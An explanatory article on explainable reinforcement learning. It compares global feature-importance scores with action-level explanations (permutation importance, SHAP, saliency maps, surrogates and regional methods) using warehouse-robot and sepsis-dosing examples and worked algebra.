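# Global feature importance and action-level explanation for reinforcement-learning agents

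## Two ways to say which inputs matter to an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. These agents play games, steer robots and propose doses of medicine. Most now store what they have learned in a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's numbers why the agent acts as it does. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that studies this problem, and much of the work tries to identify which of the agent's inputs matter, either overall or for a particular action. A global importance score gives each input a single rating for the agent's behaviour as a whole, while an action-level explanation rates the inputs for one action, such as braking or giving a drug.

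### A robot in a warehouse

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) trained two simulated robots to fetch shelves on a grid of 11 by 10 cells. The grid holds 32 shelves, two of which are wanted for delivery at any time. At each time step, a robot drives forward one cell, turns left, turns right, or loads the shelf it has reached. If the robot is already carrying a shelf, the loading action sets it down instead. The only reward is 1, given each time a wanted shelf reaches a goal cell.

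The state is the situation at one time step and consists of features, the variables that the agent observes. For the robot, these might be what it carries (nothing, a wanted shelf or an unwanted one), the direction and distance of the nearest wanted shelf, and the positions of the goal cell and the other robot. The policy is the rule that turns a state into action probabilities. A good policy gives loading a probability close to 1 when the robot is next to a wanted shelf.

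Training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Suppose the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is 0.9, and a robot that loads now will deliver on its tenth step. Ignoring later deliveries, Q(s, load) is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Turning left first wastes two steps, the turn and the turn back, so Q(s, turn left) is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy chooses the action. If the policy always loads in this state, V(s) is also about 0.39.

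The visit distribution is how often the agent is in each state when it follows its own policy. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) calls it the steady-state distribution. For example, a warehouse robot spends most of its steps driving and turning, and only a few loading. Averages over states usually use this distribution as their weights.

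### Four techniques

Permutation importance shuffles one feature. The analyst records many visited states, takes the column of values for that feature, say what the robot carries, and deals the values out again at random while every other feature stays put. The policy then chooses afresh in each altered state, and the score is the share of states in which its choice changes:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi(s_n^{\text{feature } i \text{ shuffled}}) \neq \pi(s_n)\right]$$

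If shuffling a feature changes 180 of 1,000 chosen actions, the feature scores 0.18. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this permutation ranking to a policy that doses fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It also uses a blunter method, feature pruning, which removes a feature's input from the network and measures how much the policy's behaviour changes. A known weakness of shuffling is that it can produce states that never occur, such as a patient with healthy blood pressure and a severity score that only failing circulation would produce. A policy's response to an impossible patient is hard to interpret.

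For a single state, SHAP replaces many combinations of features with values from other states and records how an output changes as each feature's original value is restored. A feature's SHAP value approximates its Shapley value, which is the average of these changes over every order in which the features could be restored. Each feature gets one signed number per state. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two actions are coded as −1 and +1. A positive value means that the feature pushes the policy toward the action coded +1, and a negative value means that it pushes the policy toward the other action.

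The analyst chooses which output SHAP explains, and published studies differ in this choice more than their shared label suggests. Beechey and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that some applied SHAP to the value function, V(s), and others to the chosen action or the action probabilities. They separate three targets: behaviour (which action the agent takes), outcome (the return that follows from acting on the information) and prediction (an estimate of that return). *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same three targets. For example, a robot halfway down a long aisle drives forward whether the goal is six cells away or nine, so the distance hardly affects its behaviour there, but it changes the predicted return a good deal. Someone who applies SHAP to V(s) and reads the result as an explanation of the robot's actions will overestimate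 how much the distance affects them.

Treating the chosen action as a number causes a different problem when there are more than two actions. Hiding a feature means averaging the action numbers over the states the agent might be in. If forward is 1, turn left is 2 and turn right is 3, the average of "forward" and "turn right" is "turn left", which the policy would not choose in either state. Beechey and colleagues avoid this by explaining the probability of each action separately.

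Averaging the SHAP values of single states gives a global score for each feature. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) records the states a policy visits, samples some of them, computes SHAP values for each and takes the mean. It does the same with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the policy's responses near one state and uses the weights as importances. The most common SHAP average, mean absolute SHAP, drops the signs before averaging. Qian and colleagues plot it for three agents that learned the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man by different algorithms. One agent took the same action throughout the recorded games, and all its scores were close to zero, as they should be when there is no variation in the action for a feature to explain.

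A saliency map does for pictures what the other scores do for lists of variables. It marks the parts of an input image whose change most alters the agent's output. In the version by Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, the change is a small blur. Blurring the ball in a game of Pong, for instance, leaves the network less certain where the ball is. The saliency of a spot is half the squared distance between the network's outputs before and after:

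$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Here I is the original run of frames, I′ is the run with the current frame blurred at that spot, and π_u is the list of raw scores, one per action, which the network later converts into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues repeat the measurement for patches of five pixels across the frame and draw a second map from the change in V(s). *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) points out that when an agent learns action values instead of a policy, each output of its network mixes how good the state is with how good the action is. A bright patch may therefore mark something that affects the agent's prospects but has little to do with its choice of action.

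A surrogate is a simpler, readable model that learns to imitate the policy from a record of states and the actions taken in them, without perturbing anything. Qian and colleagues ran each trained agent for 1,000 episodes, recorded every visited state with its action, and fitted a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the record. The trees generally did best, and linear regression was weakest in most settings. Veronese and colleagues fitted logical rules. One rule has the robot turn right when it carries a wanted shelf and a goal cell lies to the east. A reader can see which features the rule uses and count how often each feature appears in the full set of rules.

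This method explains the copy, and its findings apply to the original only as far as the copy is faithful. The same concern applies, in milder form, to every technique here. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the policy really depends on. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), researchers commonly test it by removing the features that an explanation rates as critical and checking whether performance drops, then removing the others and checking that it does not. The test is useful, but it measures performance, and a feature can affect behaviour without affecting performance. For example, if two routes to the goal are equally long, whatever makes the robot pick the left one will look unimportant.

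### Three averages

The most complete account of a policy would give one signed number for each combination of feature, action and visited state. With four features and four actions, that makes sixteen numbers per state, over thousands of states. A global score reduces these to four numbers, one per feature, and may average over states, actions, and positive and negative effects to do so.

Averaging signed Shapley values over states does not measure a feature's global importance, because positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose that a wanted shelf is within reach in a quarter of the robot's states, and that the distance to the shelf raises the probability of loading by 0.6 there. In the remaining states the distance is larger and lowers that probability by 0.2. The average, weighted by how often the states occur, is 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0. These numbers are made up, but Beechey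 and colleagues prove that signed Shapley values for an action's probability always average to zero over the visit distribution. Summing over actions also gives zero, because probabilities sum to 1 and whatever a feature adds to the probability of loading must come from the probabilities of driving and turning.

Mean absolute SHAP avoids the cancellation by averaging absolute values over states. In the example it is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3, which shows that distance matters for loading but not in which direction. Whether it also averages over actions depends on the output being explained. If the output is the probability of loading, the score applies only to loading. If it is the probability of whichever action the policy chose, the score averages over actions, weighting each by how often the policy takes it. The two scores look the same in a bar chart, so it is worth checking which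 one a published chart shows.

In its usual form, permutation importance averages over three things at once: all the recorded states, the different kinds of action change, and the direction of each change. It counts a switch from "load" to "forward" the same as one from "turn left" to "turn right". It also makes no distinction between a shuffle that makes the robot load when it would have driven on and one that stops it from loading.

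Both measures can be limited to a single action. Shuffling a feature and counting changes only in the states where the robot originally loaded gives a permutation score for loading alone. Tracking the probability of loading in all states is slightly different, because it also picks up features that keep the robot from loading at the wrong moment. Gross uses permutation ranking to label individual states, so that users can query which features drive the decisions along a particular course of treatment.

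The saliency formula of Greydanus and colleagues is a mixed case. It describes a single moment rather than an average over states, but it sums squared changes across the scores of all the actions. This sum doesn't show which actions' scores changed or whether they rose or fell. A bright region in the saliency map therefore affects the policy's output, but it may not be the reason the agent took its action.

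### Two meanings of "action-level"

The term "action-level explanation" is used for answers to two different questions. A warehouse manager may ask why the robot loaded this shelf just now. The answer is a single-decision explanation, which covers one decision in one state and doesn't average over states or, ideally, over actions. The manager may also ask what the robot relies on when it loads shelves. This calls for a per-action summary, which covers one action across all the states where the robot takes it.

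*STACHE* (2025) explains single decisions. Its method searches outward from one state to find the whole connected region of states in which the policy chooses the same action, and the smallest change that would produce a different action. A feature that cannot vary within the region matters a great deal to the decision, while one that can vary widely does not. In the experiments, competent agents had narrow regions for actions that need precision, such as picking something up, and broad ones for general navigation. Veronese and colleagues instead measure the relevance of features "on an action-by-action basis", meaning across all the rules for an action such as loading or turning left. Both studies look below the level of the whole policy, but their results are not equivalent, because *STACHE* describes one decision and Veronese and colleagues average over many.

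Surveys of the field do not settle the usage. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain the policy, a sequence of steps, or the choice of one action in one state. Feature importance appears under both policy-level and action-level methods. It is one of the two main action-level headings, with 54 papers, including 32 on saliency maps and 13 that use SHAP. Under policy-level methods, six papers use SHAP to summarise a policy. Four papers are in both lists. Saulières treats SHAP as a policy-level method when someone computes it for every state of an episode and looks at the values together. This seems fair, since the calculation in each state is the same and only the treatment of the results differs. Surrogates go under the policy heading, although a decision tree also explains each decision it reproduces.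 The scheme has no separate category for per-action summaries, which cover one action taken across many states.

Saulières describes two other classifications. Puiutta and Veith call an explanation "local" if it covers one choice of action and "global" if it covers the whole policy. Milani and colleagues make feature importance its own category, alongside the learning process and long-term behaviour. Cheng and colleagues sort methods by what the explanation points to (features, states, training data or the model itself), which puts every method that ranks inputs in one category, whatever it averages over. A method's label is therefore a poor guide to its scale, and what the method averages over is a better one.

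### What people use them for

Someone who must approve a policy before it goes into service wants to know which inputs it depends on overall. Gross presents the sepsis analysis as a way for clinicians to investigate a treatment policy before deployment. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) reports global scores (mean absolute SHAP) for an agent that runs industrial air compressors. In the well-trained agent, the pressure and the first forecast value dominated. In a version stopped after five rounds of training, the level of one compressor ranked first. The paper calls this ranking incorrect and concludes that attributions are meaningful only once the agent is competent. That conclusion is doubtful, because a half-trained agent may really depend on the compressor level. In that case the score is faithful and reveals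 a fault in the agent that an audit should find.

Designers also use whole-policy scores to choose inputs. A sensor costs money and an extra variable can slow learning, and the decision to keep or drop an input applies to every action. Veronese and colleagues scrambled the values in their learned rules one feature at a time. Scrambling the other robot's position had the least effect on how well the rules matched the agents' behaviour, and the researchers suggest that this feature could be left out of the description of the warehouse. The class-aware study instead adds an input and compares the importance rankings with and without it.

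Debugging tends to start from a complaint about one behaviour. If the robot drives well but keeps picking up unwanted shelves, an engineer needs to know which features influence loading, across enough cases to tell a consistent pattern from chance. Saliency maps can help in a similar way using single frames. Greydanus and colleagues applied theirs to games in which their agents played badly, to look for the causes of the poor decisions.

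Justification concerns a decision that someone has to accept, contest or answer for. *STACHE* starts from the observation that an agent's total reward does not reveal the logic behind individual actions. Similarly, a doctor who knows only that a dosing policy does well on average cannot tell why it proposed a particular dose for a patient. The doctor wants to know which of the patient's readings led to that dose and whether a slightly different reading would have changed it.

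## When an average over the whole policy hides a feature

The warehouse robot seldom loads, so an importance score averaged over all its steps mainly reflects driving and turning. A feature that matters only for loading can therefore rank near the bottom. How low it ranks depends on how often the robot loads, and the exact relation can be derived with a little algebra.

### The global score as a weighted mean

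To break a permutation score into its parts, suppose an analyst sorts the recorded states by the action that the policy originally chose. Action a accounts for a fraction p(a) of the states, and I_a(f) is the share of that group in which shuffling feature f changes the choice. Adding up the changed states group by group gives the global score:

$$I(f) = \sum_a p(a)\, I_a(f)$$

The equation is exact if one shuffle across all the states supplies the replacement values for every group. It also holds for mean absolute SHAP when the output is the probability of the chosen action. Signed Shapley values need separate treatment because positive and negative values cancel when averaged.

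If shuffling a feature f has an effect only in states where the policy takes action a, every other term is zero and I(f) = p(a) I_a(f). Since I_a(f) cannot exceed 1, the global score cannot exceed p(a). If the robot loads on 5% of its steps, a feature that matters only in those states scores at most 0.05, even if loading depends on it completely.

Few features strictly meet that condition, because shuffling removes the trigger for loading from some states and adds it to others. Suppose the robot loads exactly when a yes-or-no feature is true, and the feature is true in a fraction p of the states. Shuffling then changes the choice in a fraction 1 − p of the loading states and a fraction p of the rest, so the global score is 2p(1 − p), or 0.095 for p = 0.05. That is nearly double the earlier ceiling, but still low for a feature that fully determines whether the robot loads.

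Statisticians found the same problem in classifiers. *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests* (Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix, 2013) described the overall permutation score as roughly an average of class-specific scores weighted by class frequency, so the larger class dominates. *Scalable Data Classification for Security and Privacy* (2020) computes importance separately for each class for this reason. The developers wanted to know, for example, whether the address label depended on address-related features, which an overall score cannot show.

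### Loading on one step in twenty

Suppose the robot moves on 95% of its steps and loads on 5%, and that two of its features have these (invented) permutation scores:

| Feature | Moving | Loading | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.2875 |
| Shelf in front | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.064 |

The equation gives the last column. Distance scores 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.2875, and "shelf in front" scores 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.064. For loading, the shelf is 18 times as important as the distance, but it comes second in the global ranking, with less than a quarter of the distance's score.

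To find where the order changes, let p be the share of steps spent loading. Distance then scores 0.30 − 0.25p and the shelf scores 0.02 + 0.88p. The two are equal at p = 0.28/1.13, or about 24.8%. Whenever loading takes up less than that, the global ranking is the reverse of the ranking for loading. The general form is

$$p^* = \frac{d_{\text{rest}}}{d_{\text{rest}} + d_a}$$

where d_a is the decisive feature's lead for action a (here 0.85) and d_rest is its rival's lead everywhere else (here 0.28). Rarity alone does not reverse a ranking. If distance scored only 0.05 for moving, its lead there would be 0.03 and the threshold would drop to 3.4%, so a robot that loads on 5% of its steps would have the shelf on top.

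The share p also depends on how the designer divides time into steps. If every move took two steps instead of one and loading still took one, the robot would load on 2.6% of its steps and the shelf's score would fall from 0.064 to about 0.043. The robot's route and its reasons for loading would not change.

Janitza and colleagues measured this effect in simulations with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They generated 15 informative features, which differed between two classes, and 50 noise features, then reduced the smaller class from 50% of the cases to 1%. With 500 cases and the smaller class at 1%, the standard permutation score ranked informative features above noise no better than chance, while a score that weights both classes equally still separated them. With 1,000 cases, neither score became much less accurate until the smaller class fell below 10%.

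Part of that failure came from the forests, which had learned to predict the larger class almost every time. A policy that loads reliably does not have this fault, so the simulations probably overstate how much averaging alone would affect its scores. Equal weighting would still improve the robot's ranking, giving the shelf 0.46 and the distance 0.175, but the result would no longer describe the robot's typical step.

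### Features that interact

The global score is a weighted mean of the regional scores for any division of the states, not just a division by action. If region k contains a fraction P_k of the states, the global score is the sum over all regions of P_k times the score in region k. Other divisions are useful because one action label can cover several different decisions, and a feature may affect only some of them. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, the direction of the goal cell may matter a great deal when a robot is carrying a wanted shelf and not at all when it is carrying nothing.

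Interactions do more harm to averages of effects than to averages of sizes. A partial dependence curve is an average of effects: the analyst sets one feature to the same value in every recorded state, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, built a case in which such a curve fails. They drew three independent features between −1 and 1 and made the outcome, apart from noise,

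$$y = \begin{cases} 3x_1 + x_3 & \text{if } x_3 > 0 \\ -3x_1 + x_3 & \text{if } x_3 \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A small neural network trained on 500 examples learned this well, explaining 94% of the variance in new data. But its partial dependence curve for x₁ was almost flat, because the rising lines from one half of the data and the falling lines from the other cancelled out in the average. Someone who looked only at the curve would conclude that x₁ has no influence.

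Permutation importance would detect x₁ here, because shuffling it changes the output in both halves. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) explains such disagreements by separating a feature's pure effect, with all other features averaged away, from its full effect, with all other features present. For the function 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is −1 or 1 equally often, the pure effect of x₁ is zero and the full effect is 3x₁x₂. Among cases with x₂ = 1, both effects are 3x₁. Shapley values fall in between, because they divide an interaction among the features involved.

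An interaction can make a feature's effects cancel out in an averaged curve. The feature still shows up in a score that ignores signs, but it may rank too low if it matters only in a region the agent seldom visits.

### Features that stand in for each other

Correlated features are a problem mainly for scores that involve retraining. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance removes a feature, refits the model and measures how much worse it predicts. If another feature carries the same information, the refitted model uses that one instead, so the removed feature looks unimportant.

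Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, worked out how large the effect is in linear regression. Let β be a feature's coefficient in the model, and let Δ run from 0 for independent features to 1 for features that are perfect copies of each other. Taking importance as the square root of the increase in squared error, they obtained

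$$\text{shuffling: } \beta\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)} \qquad\qquad \text{LOCO: approximately } \beta(1-\Delta)$$

Collinearity affects the first formula only through the feature's variance, but in the second it shrinks the score towards zero. With two features and Δ = 0.9, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.99, the exact LOCO score is only 0.14β, compared with β when the features are independent. The LOCO formula depends on a conjecture about how the remaining features absorb the missing coefficient, and the researchers' simulations fitted it closely.

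The same pattern appears in real data. In a wine-quality dataset analysed in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024), citric acidity was one of the most predictive features on its own but had a small LOCO score because the other features made it redundant. Removing features in pairs reveals such cases. According to *iLOCO* (2025), two important and strongly correlated features each have a LOCO score near zero, but removing both makes the model's predictions much worse.

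Both kinds of score are valid, but Bladen and colleagues distinguish how sensitive a given model is to a feature from whether the prediction task needs that feature. Shuffling suits an auditor who wants to know what a trained policy depends on. A designer who wants to drop a sensor can retrain without it, and a low LOCO score then supports dropping it. Gross's feature pruning of the sepsis policy removes an input without retraining, so like shuffling it measures how sensitive the trained policy is to that input.

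Shuffling can assign zero importance to features that an action depends on, a weakness the linear formula does not show. Suppose a robot has a camera and a bumper that both detect every shelf, and the policy loads if either one detects a shelf. When the analyst shuffles only the camera's readings, the bumper still triggers loading in every state where the robot loaded before, so the camera's importance for loading is zero. The bumper's importance is zero for the same reason. Loading depends entirely on the two sensors, but the analyst can see this only by shuffling their readings together.

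### Rare actions with large consequences

The weights p(a) depend on how often the agent takes each action, regardless of what is at stake. If a self-driving car brakes hard on one step in ten thousand, in response to a single obstacle signal, the formula 2p(1 − p) gives that signal a global score of about 0.0002. An auditor who sorts features by score would be unlikely to reach it.

One correction is to multiply each changed choice by its cost, meaning the drop in action value from the original action to the new one. For the robot that turned left instead of loading, the drop was about 0.07. Suppose that a changed choice costs L on average in loading states and M in moving states. The shelf then outranks the distance if

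$$0.05 \times 0.85\,L > 0.95 \times 0.28\,M$$

that is, if L is more than about 6.3 times M. Whether it is depends on the warehouse. A missed shelf may cost two steps, or it may hold up a delivery.

Cost weighting needs reliable action values, but value estimates are often poor for actions the agent rarely takes. It also gives no weight to features that change what the agent does without changing the return. Reporting both the plain and cost-weighted scores is therefore better than replacing the plain score.

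### When the global score is safe

If one feature outranks another for every action, it also ranks higher globally, however often the agent takes each action. Each global score is a weighted mean of the per-action scores, so the difference between the two features' global scores is a sum of terms that are all positive or zero. When the per-action rankings agree, a single chart is a fair summary of all of them.

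A global score also limits how important a feature can be for any one action. Since every term in the sum is at least zero,

$$I_a(f) \le \frac{I(f)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose the colour of the floor has a global score of 0.001. Its importance for loading is then at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, so an engineer can safely ignore it unless another feature can substitute for it. The limit for "shelf in front" is 0.064/0.05 = 1.28, which is uninformative because no score can exceed 1. A low global score is therefore good evidence that a feature matters little for a common action, but for a rare action the score must also be much smaller than the action's frequency.

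Averaged curves are safe under a different condition, which is that the feature does not interact with any other. Its effect is then the same in every state, and Herbinger and colleagues prove that the individual curves behind the global one coincide. If the features are also independent, the pure, partial and full effects in *GRANITE* agree, so the choice of explanation method no longer matters.

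Policies rarely meet this condition, because converting raw scores into probabilities creates interactions between features. For example, when a policy chooses between two actions whose raw scores are simple sums of the features, raising the difference between the scores by 0.1 changes each action's probability by about 0.025 if both are equally likely, but by less than 0.002 if one already has a probability of 98%. An analyst may therefore need several curves per feature to describe the policy's probabilities, even when one simple curve per feature describes its raw scores.

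The global score is also the right answer to some questions. If a sensor will give random readings for a whole shift, the global permutation score is the share of steps on which the robot acts differently, which is 0.064 for the shelf detector. Janitza and colleagues similarly consider the standard score in their own field suitable for measuring how much the error rate rises without a feature.

### Splitting the states into regions

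When a global score could mislead, the obvious remedy is to compute one score per action. Another, from general machine learning, is to let an algorithm find groups of cases that the model treats alike. Britton (2019) called the results regional explanations in *VINE*. In his bicycle-hire example, warm weather increases the number of riders overall, but temperature may not matter in pouring rain. His program draws a curve for each case, clusters curves of similar shape and looks for a short description of each cluster.

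Herbinger and colleagues object that clustering without regard to the features behind the differences can mislead. Their method, GADGET, splits the input space directly. It works as follows:

1. For each case, compute how the output changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed, and centre the resulting curve on its own mean.
2. Measure heterogeneity, the squared distance between these individual curves and their average.
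3. Try every split of the data on every candidate feature, and keep the one that leaves the least heterogeneity in the two halves, summed over all the features of interest.
4. Repeat within each half until the remaining heterogeneity is small or there are enough regions.

In the example with the flat curve, GADGET split the data at x₃ = −0.003, almost exactly where the rule changes. This one split removed 98.6% of the heterogeneity in the effect of x₁ and left one rising line and one falling line. The researchers also prove that repeated splitting eventually removes all the heterogeneity if the candidate features for splitting include every feature involved in an interaction. An analyst would normally stop well before that, because a hundred regions are no easier to interpret than the original network.

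Correlated features complicate the first step. When the researchers made x₁ depend closely on x₃, the individual curves included combinations of values that were absent from the network's training data. GADGET can use other kinds of curve that keep to realistic values, and with one of these it still found the right feature to split on. More generally, Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) warn in *fmeffects* that subgroups found by this kind of tree splitting have high variance, so a slightly different sample can produce different regions.

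*Effector*, a software package by Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), helps identify in advance which features need splitting. It computes two numbers for each feature, both in the units of the model's output. Importance is the spread of the average curve, and heterogeneity is the spread of the individual curves around it. A feature with high importance and low heterogeneity needs only its global curve, and one with low values of both can be left out. In the flat-curve example, x₁ would have an importance near 0 but a heterogeneity of about 1.7, a clear sign that its average hides an effect.

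Gkolemis and colleagues demonstrate the package on a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96. The heterogeneity arises because working days have two commuter peaks and other days have a single broad one. Splitting by working day, and then by temperature or year, reduced it to 55. An explanation with one global curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions, and the accepted splits raised this to 90.2%. Splitting the curve for year would have added 2.6 percentage points on its own, but the program rejected that split because the split for hour already covered the same interaction.

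As a behaviour becomes rarer, the heterogeneity score shrinks much more slowly than the importance score. Suppose a feature affects the output in a fraction p of states, always in the same way, and has no effect in the others. The spread of the average curve is proportional to p, while the spread of the individual curves around it is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.05, the second is more than four times the first. However, a split is accepted only if it adds at least 1% of explained variance, so one that isolates a region the agent almost never visits may be rejected.

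GADGET and Effector both explain models that have a single numerical output. To use them on a policy, an analyst would have to choose one output, such as the probability of loading, and that choice already partly separates the actions.

### R-LOCO and its tests

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) groups cases by their feature importances instead of by their input values. Its method, R-LOCO, first calculates how much the model's error on each case grows when each feature is left out. It then clusters cases with similar importances and assigns each case the average importances of its group. The method needs only a record of inputs and outputs, so it could run on an agent's log without access to the network.

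They tested it on three artificial functions, with independent features so that correlation could not be to blame for any errors. The first is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

with six features spread evenly between −1 and 1. When x₆ is negative, only x₁ and x₂ enter the calculation, and a good explanation should rank them on top. The second function switches between two sets of three features and adds squares and square roots. The third uses products of pairs of features and has two switches. The table gives the share of active features that each method placed at the top of its ranking, over 50 runs. Amoukou and Brunel left the switching features out of the count.

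| Method | First function | Second function | Third function |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| R-LOCO, clustering by input values | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| LOCO over all cases | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Local Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The global method gives every case the same ranking, so it is right half the time. Surprisingly, local Shapley values and LIME did no better, even though they explain each case separately. Evidently, explaining a single case does not guarantee that the explanation is specific to that case.

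Shapley values can credit an irrelevant feature because of how they treat hidden features. In the first function, x₃ has no effect on the output when x₆ is below zero. But a Shapley value averages over different orders of revealing the features, and in some of them x₃ appears while x₆ is still hidden. The calculation then averages over both halves of the function, including the half where x₃ matters. As a result, x₁ gets a Shapley value of ¾x₁ and x₃ gets ¼x₃. If x₁ is 0.1 and x₃ is 0.9, x₃ gets three times as much credit as x₁, the active feature.

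The table's figures for local Shapley values look too low, at least for the first function, so the failure may be smaller than reported. Ranking x₁ to x₄ by the exact values just calculated puts about 80% of the active features in the top two places on average, not 41%. The error that Amoukou and Brunel identify is still real, and they prove that it can occur in any function made of linear pieces.

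What counts as an error is also debatable. A Shapley value compares a case with the average case, and x₃ does affect what someone who does not yet know x₆ would predict. But an engineer asking why the robot loaded just now already knows the full state, so crediting an inactive feature would be misleading.

Real data has no known right answers, so Amoukou and Brunel set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much the predictions worsened. On a diabetes dataset, R-LOCO did better than every other method. On Californian house prices, it was best at finding the top three features, but a rival regional method was slightly better at finding the ones after those. R-LOCO relies on LOCO scores, so it shares their weakness with features that stand in for each other. It can also confuse regions that differ only in sign. For example, if the output is x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when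 it is negative, the squared errors are identical in both halves. Adding signed errors to the lists solves this.

### Which states to compare with

Splitting the states by action or by region can itself hide a decisive feature. Suppose there is always a shelf in front of the robot when it loads. To measure feature importance for loading, an engineer might select the loading states, shuffle the values of "shelf in front" among them, and count how often the policy's choice changes. Every value is "yes", so shuffling changes nothing and the feature scores zero, even though the robot would never load without a shelf in front of it.

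The replacement values must come from all states, even though the engineer counts changes only in the loading states. Suppose a shelf is in front of the robot in 10% of all states, and the robot loads in half of those. A loading state then receives "no shelf" nine times out of ten, and each time the robot does not load, so the score is 0.90, as in the example above. Moving states receive "shelf" one time in ten, and if the robot loads in a fifth of those cases, the score for moving is 0.02.

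A simple check for this mistake is to multiply each action's score by that action's frequency and add the results. If the scores come from a single shuffle across all states, the sum must equal the global score. With separate shuffles inside each group, the shelf would score 0 for loading and about 0.01 for moving, for a total of 0.01 instead of 0.064.

The 0.90 also depends partly on the warehouse. In a crowded warehouse, where the robot faces a shelf half the time, the same policy would give the feature a score of 0.50 for loading. SHAP values similarly depend on the background data, the states from which SHAP draws replacement values. If all of these are loading states, the SHAP value of "shelf in front" is zero as well. A published score for one action is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know where the replacement values came from.

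The regional methods GADGET and *GRANITE* restrict the comparison to the region, so in the first R-LOCO function x₆ would have no importance on either side of zero and would appear only in the description of the regions. R-LOCO normally averages over all the data when it leaves a feature out, which gives x₆ an importance of ⅓ in each region, the same as each of the two active features. Amoukou and Brunel also tried recalculating the scores within each cluster and found that this performed about as well, but their artificial tests did not count the switching features, which such a change would affect most.

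Drawing values from all states brings back the problem of impossible states, such as one with no shelf in front of the robot but a distance of zero to the nearest shelf. A compromise is to draw the values from states that closely resemble the loading states but in which the robot did something else, such as passing an unwanted shelf. The score then measures only how much a feature separates loading from driving past. "Shelf in front" may score low because there is a shelf in both cases, while whether the shelf is wanted would score highest.

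## Shapley values for single actions, and what happens when they are averaged

Any method that scores features for a single action has to define what the policy would do without a feature and how to share credit among features that carry the same information, like the robot's camera and bumper. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) proposed SVERL, a framework that does both, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, and extended it in their 2025 theoretical paper.

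### How Shapley values divide credit

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games. A game has a set F of n players and a characteristic function v, which gives the payoff v(C) that any coalition C of players would achieve by itself. The Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what player i adds by joining coalition C. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i, so the formula averages what i adds over every order.

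Beechey and colleagues illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of 100 seats, in which parties A and B hold 49 each and party C holds 2. Any two parties have a majority, and no party has one alone. Whatever order the parties join in, the second turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including party C with its two seats.

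Shapley proved in 1953 that no other formula meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the players' values add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between everyone taking part and no one taking part.
- **Linearity:** if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value in it is the same weighted sum.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
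- **Nullity:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

Beechey and colleagues mistakenly write that nullity follows from efficiency, linearity and symmetry. Splitting the total equally among all players satisfies those three conditions but still gives credit to a player who contributes nothing. Nullity is needed to ensure that irrelevant features receive no credit.

### The probability of one action

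In SVERL's game for behaviour, the players are the features of one state s, and the payoff is the probability of one action a. When all the features take part, the payoff is simply π(s, a), the probability that the policy gives. For smaller coalitions someone has to decide what the policy would do if it knew only some of the features. Beechey and colleagues define

$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\pi(S, a) \mid S_C = s_C\,]$$

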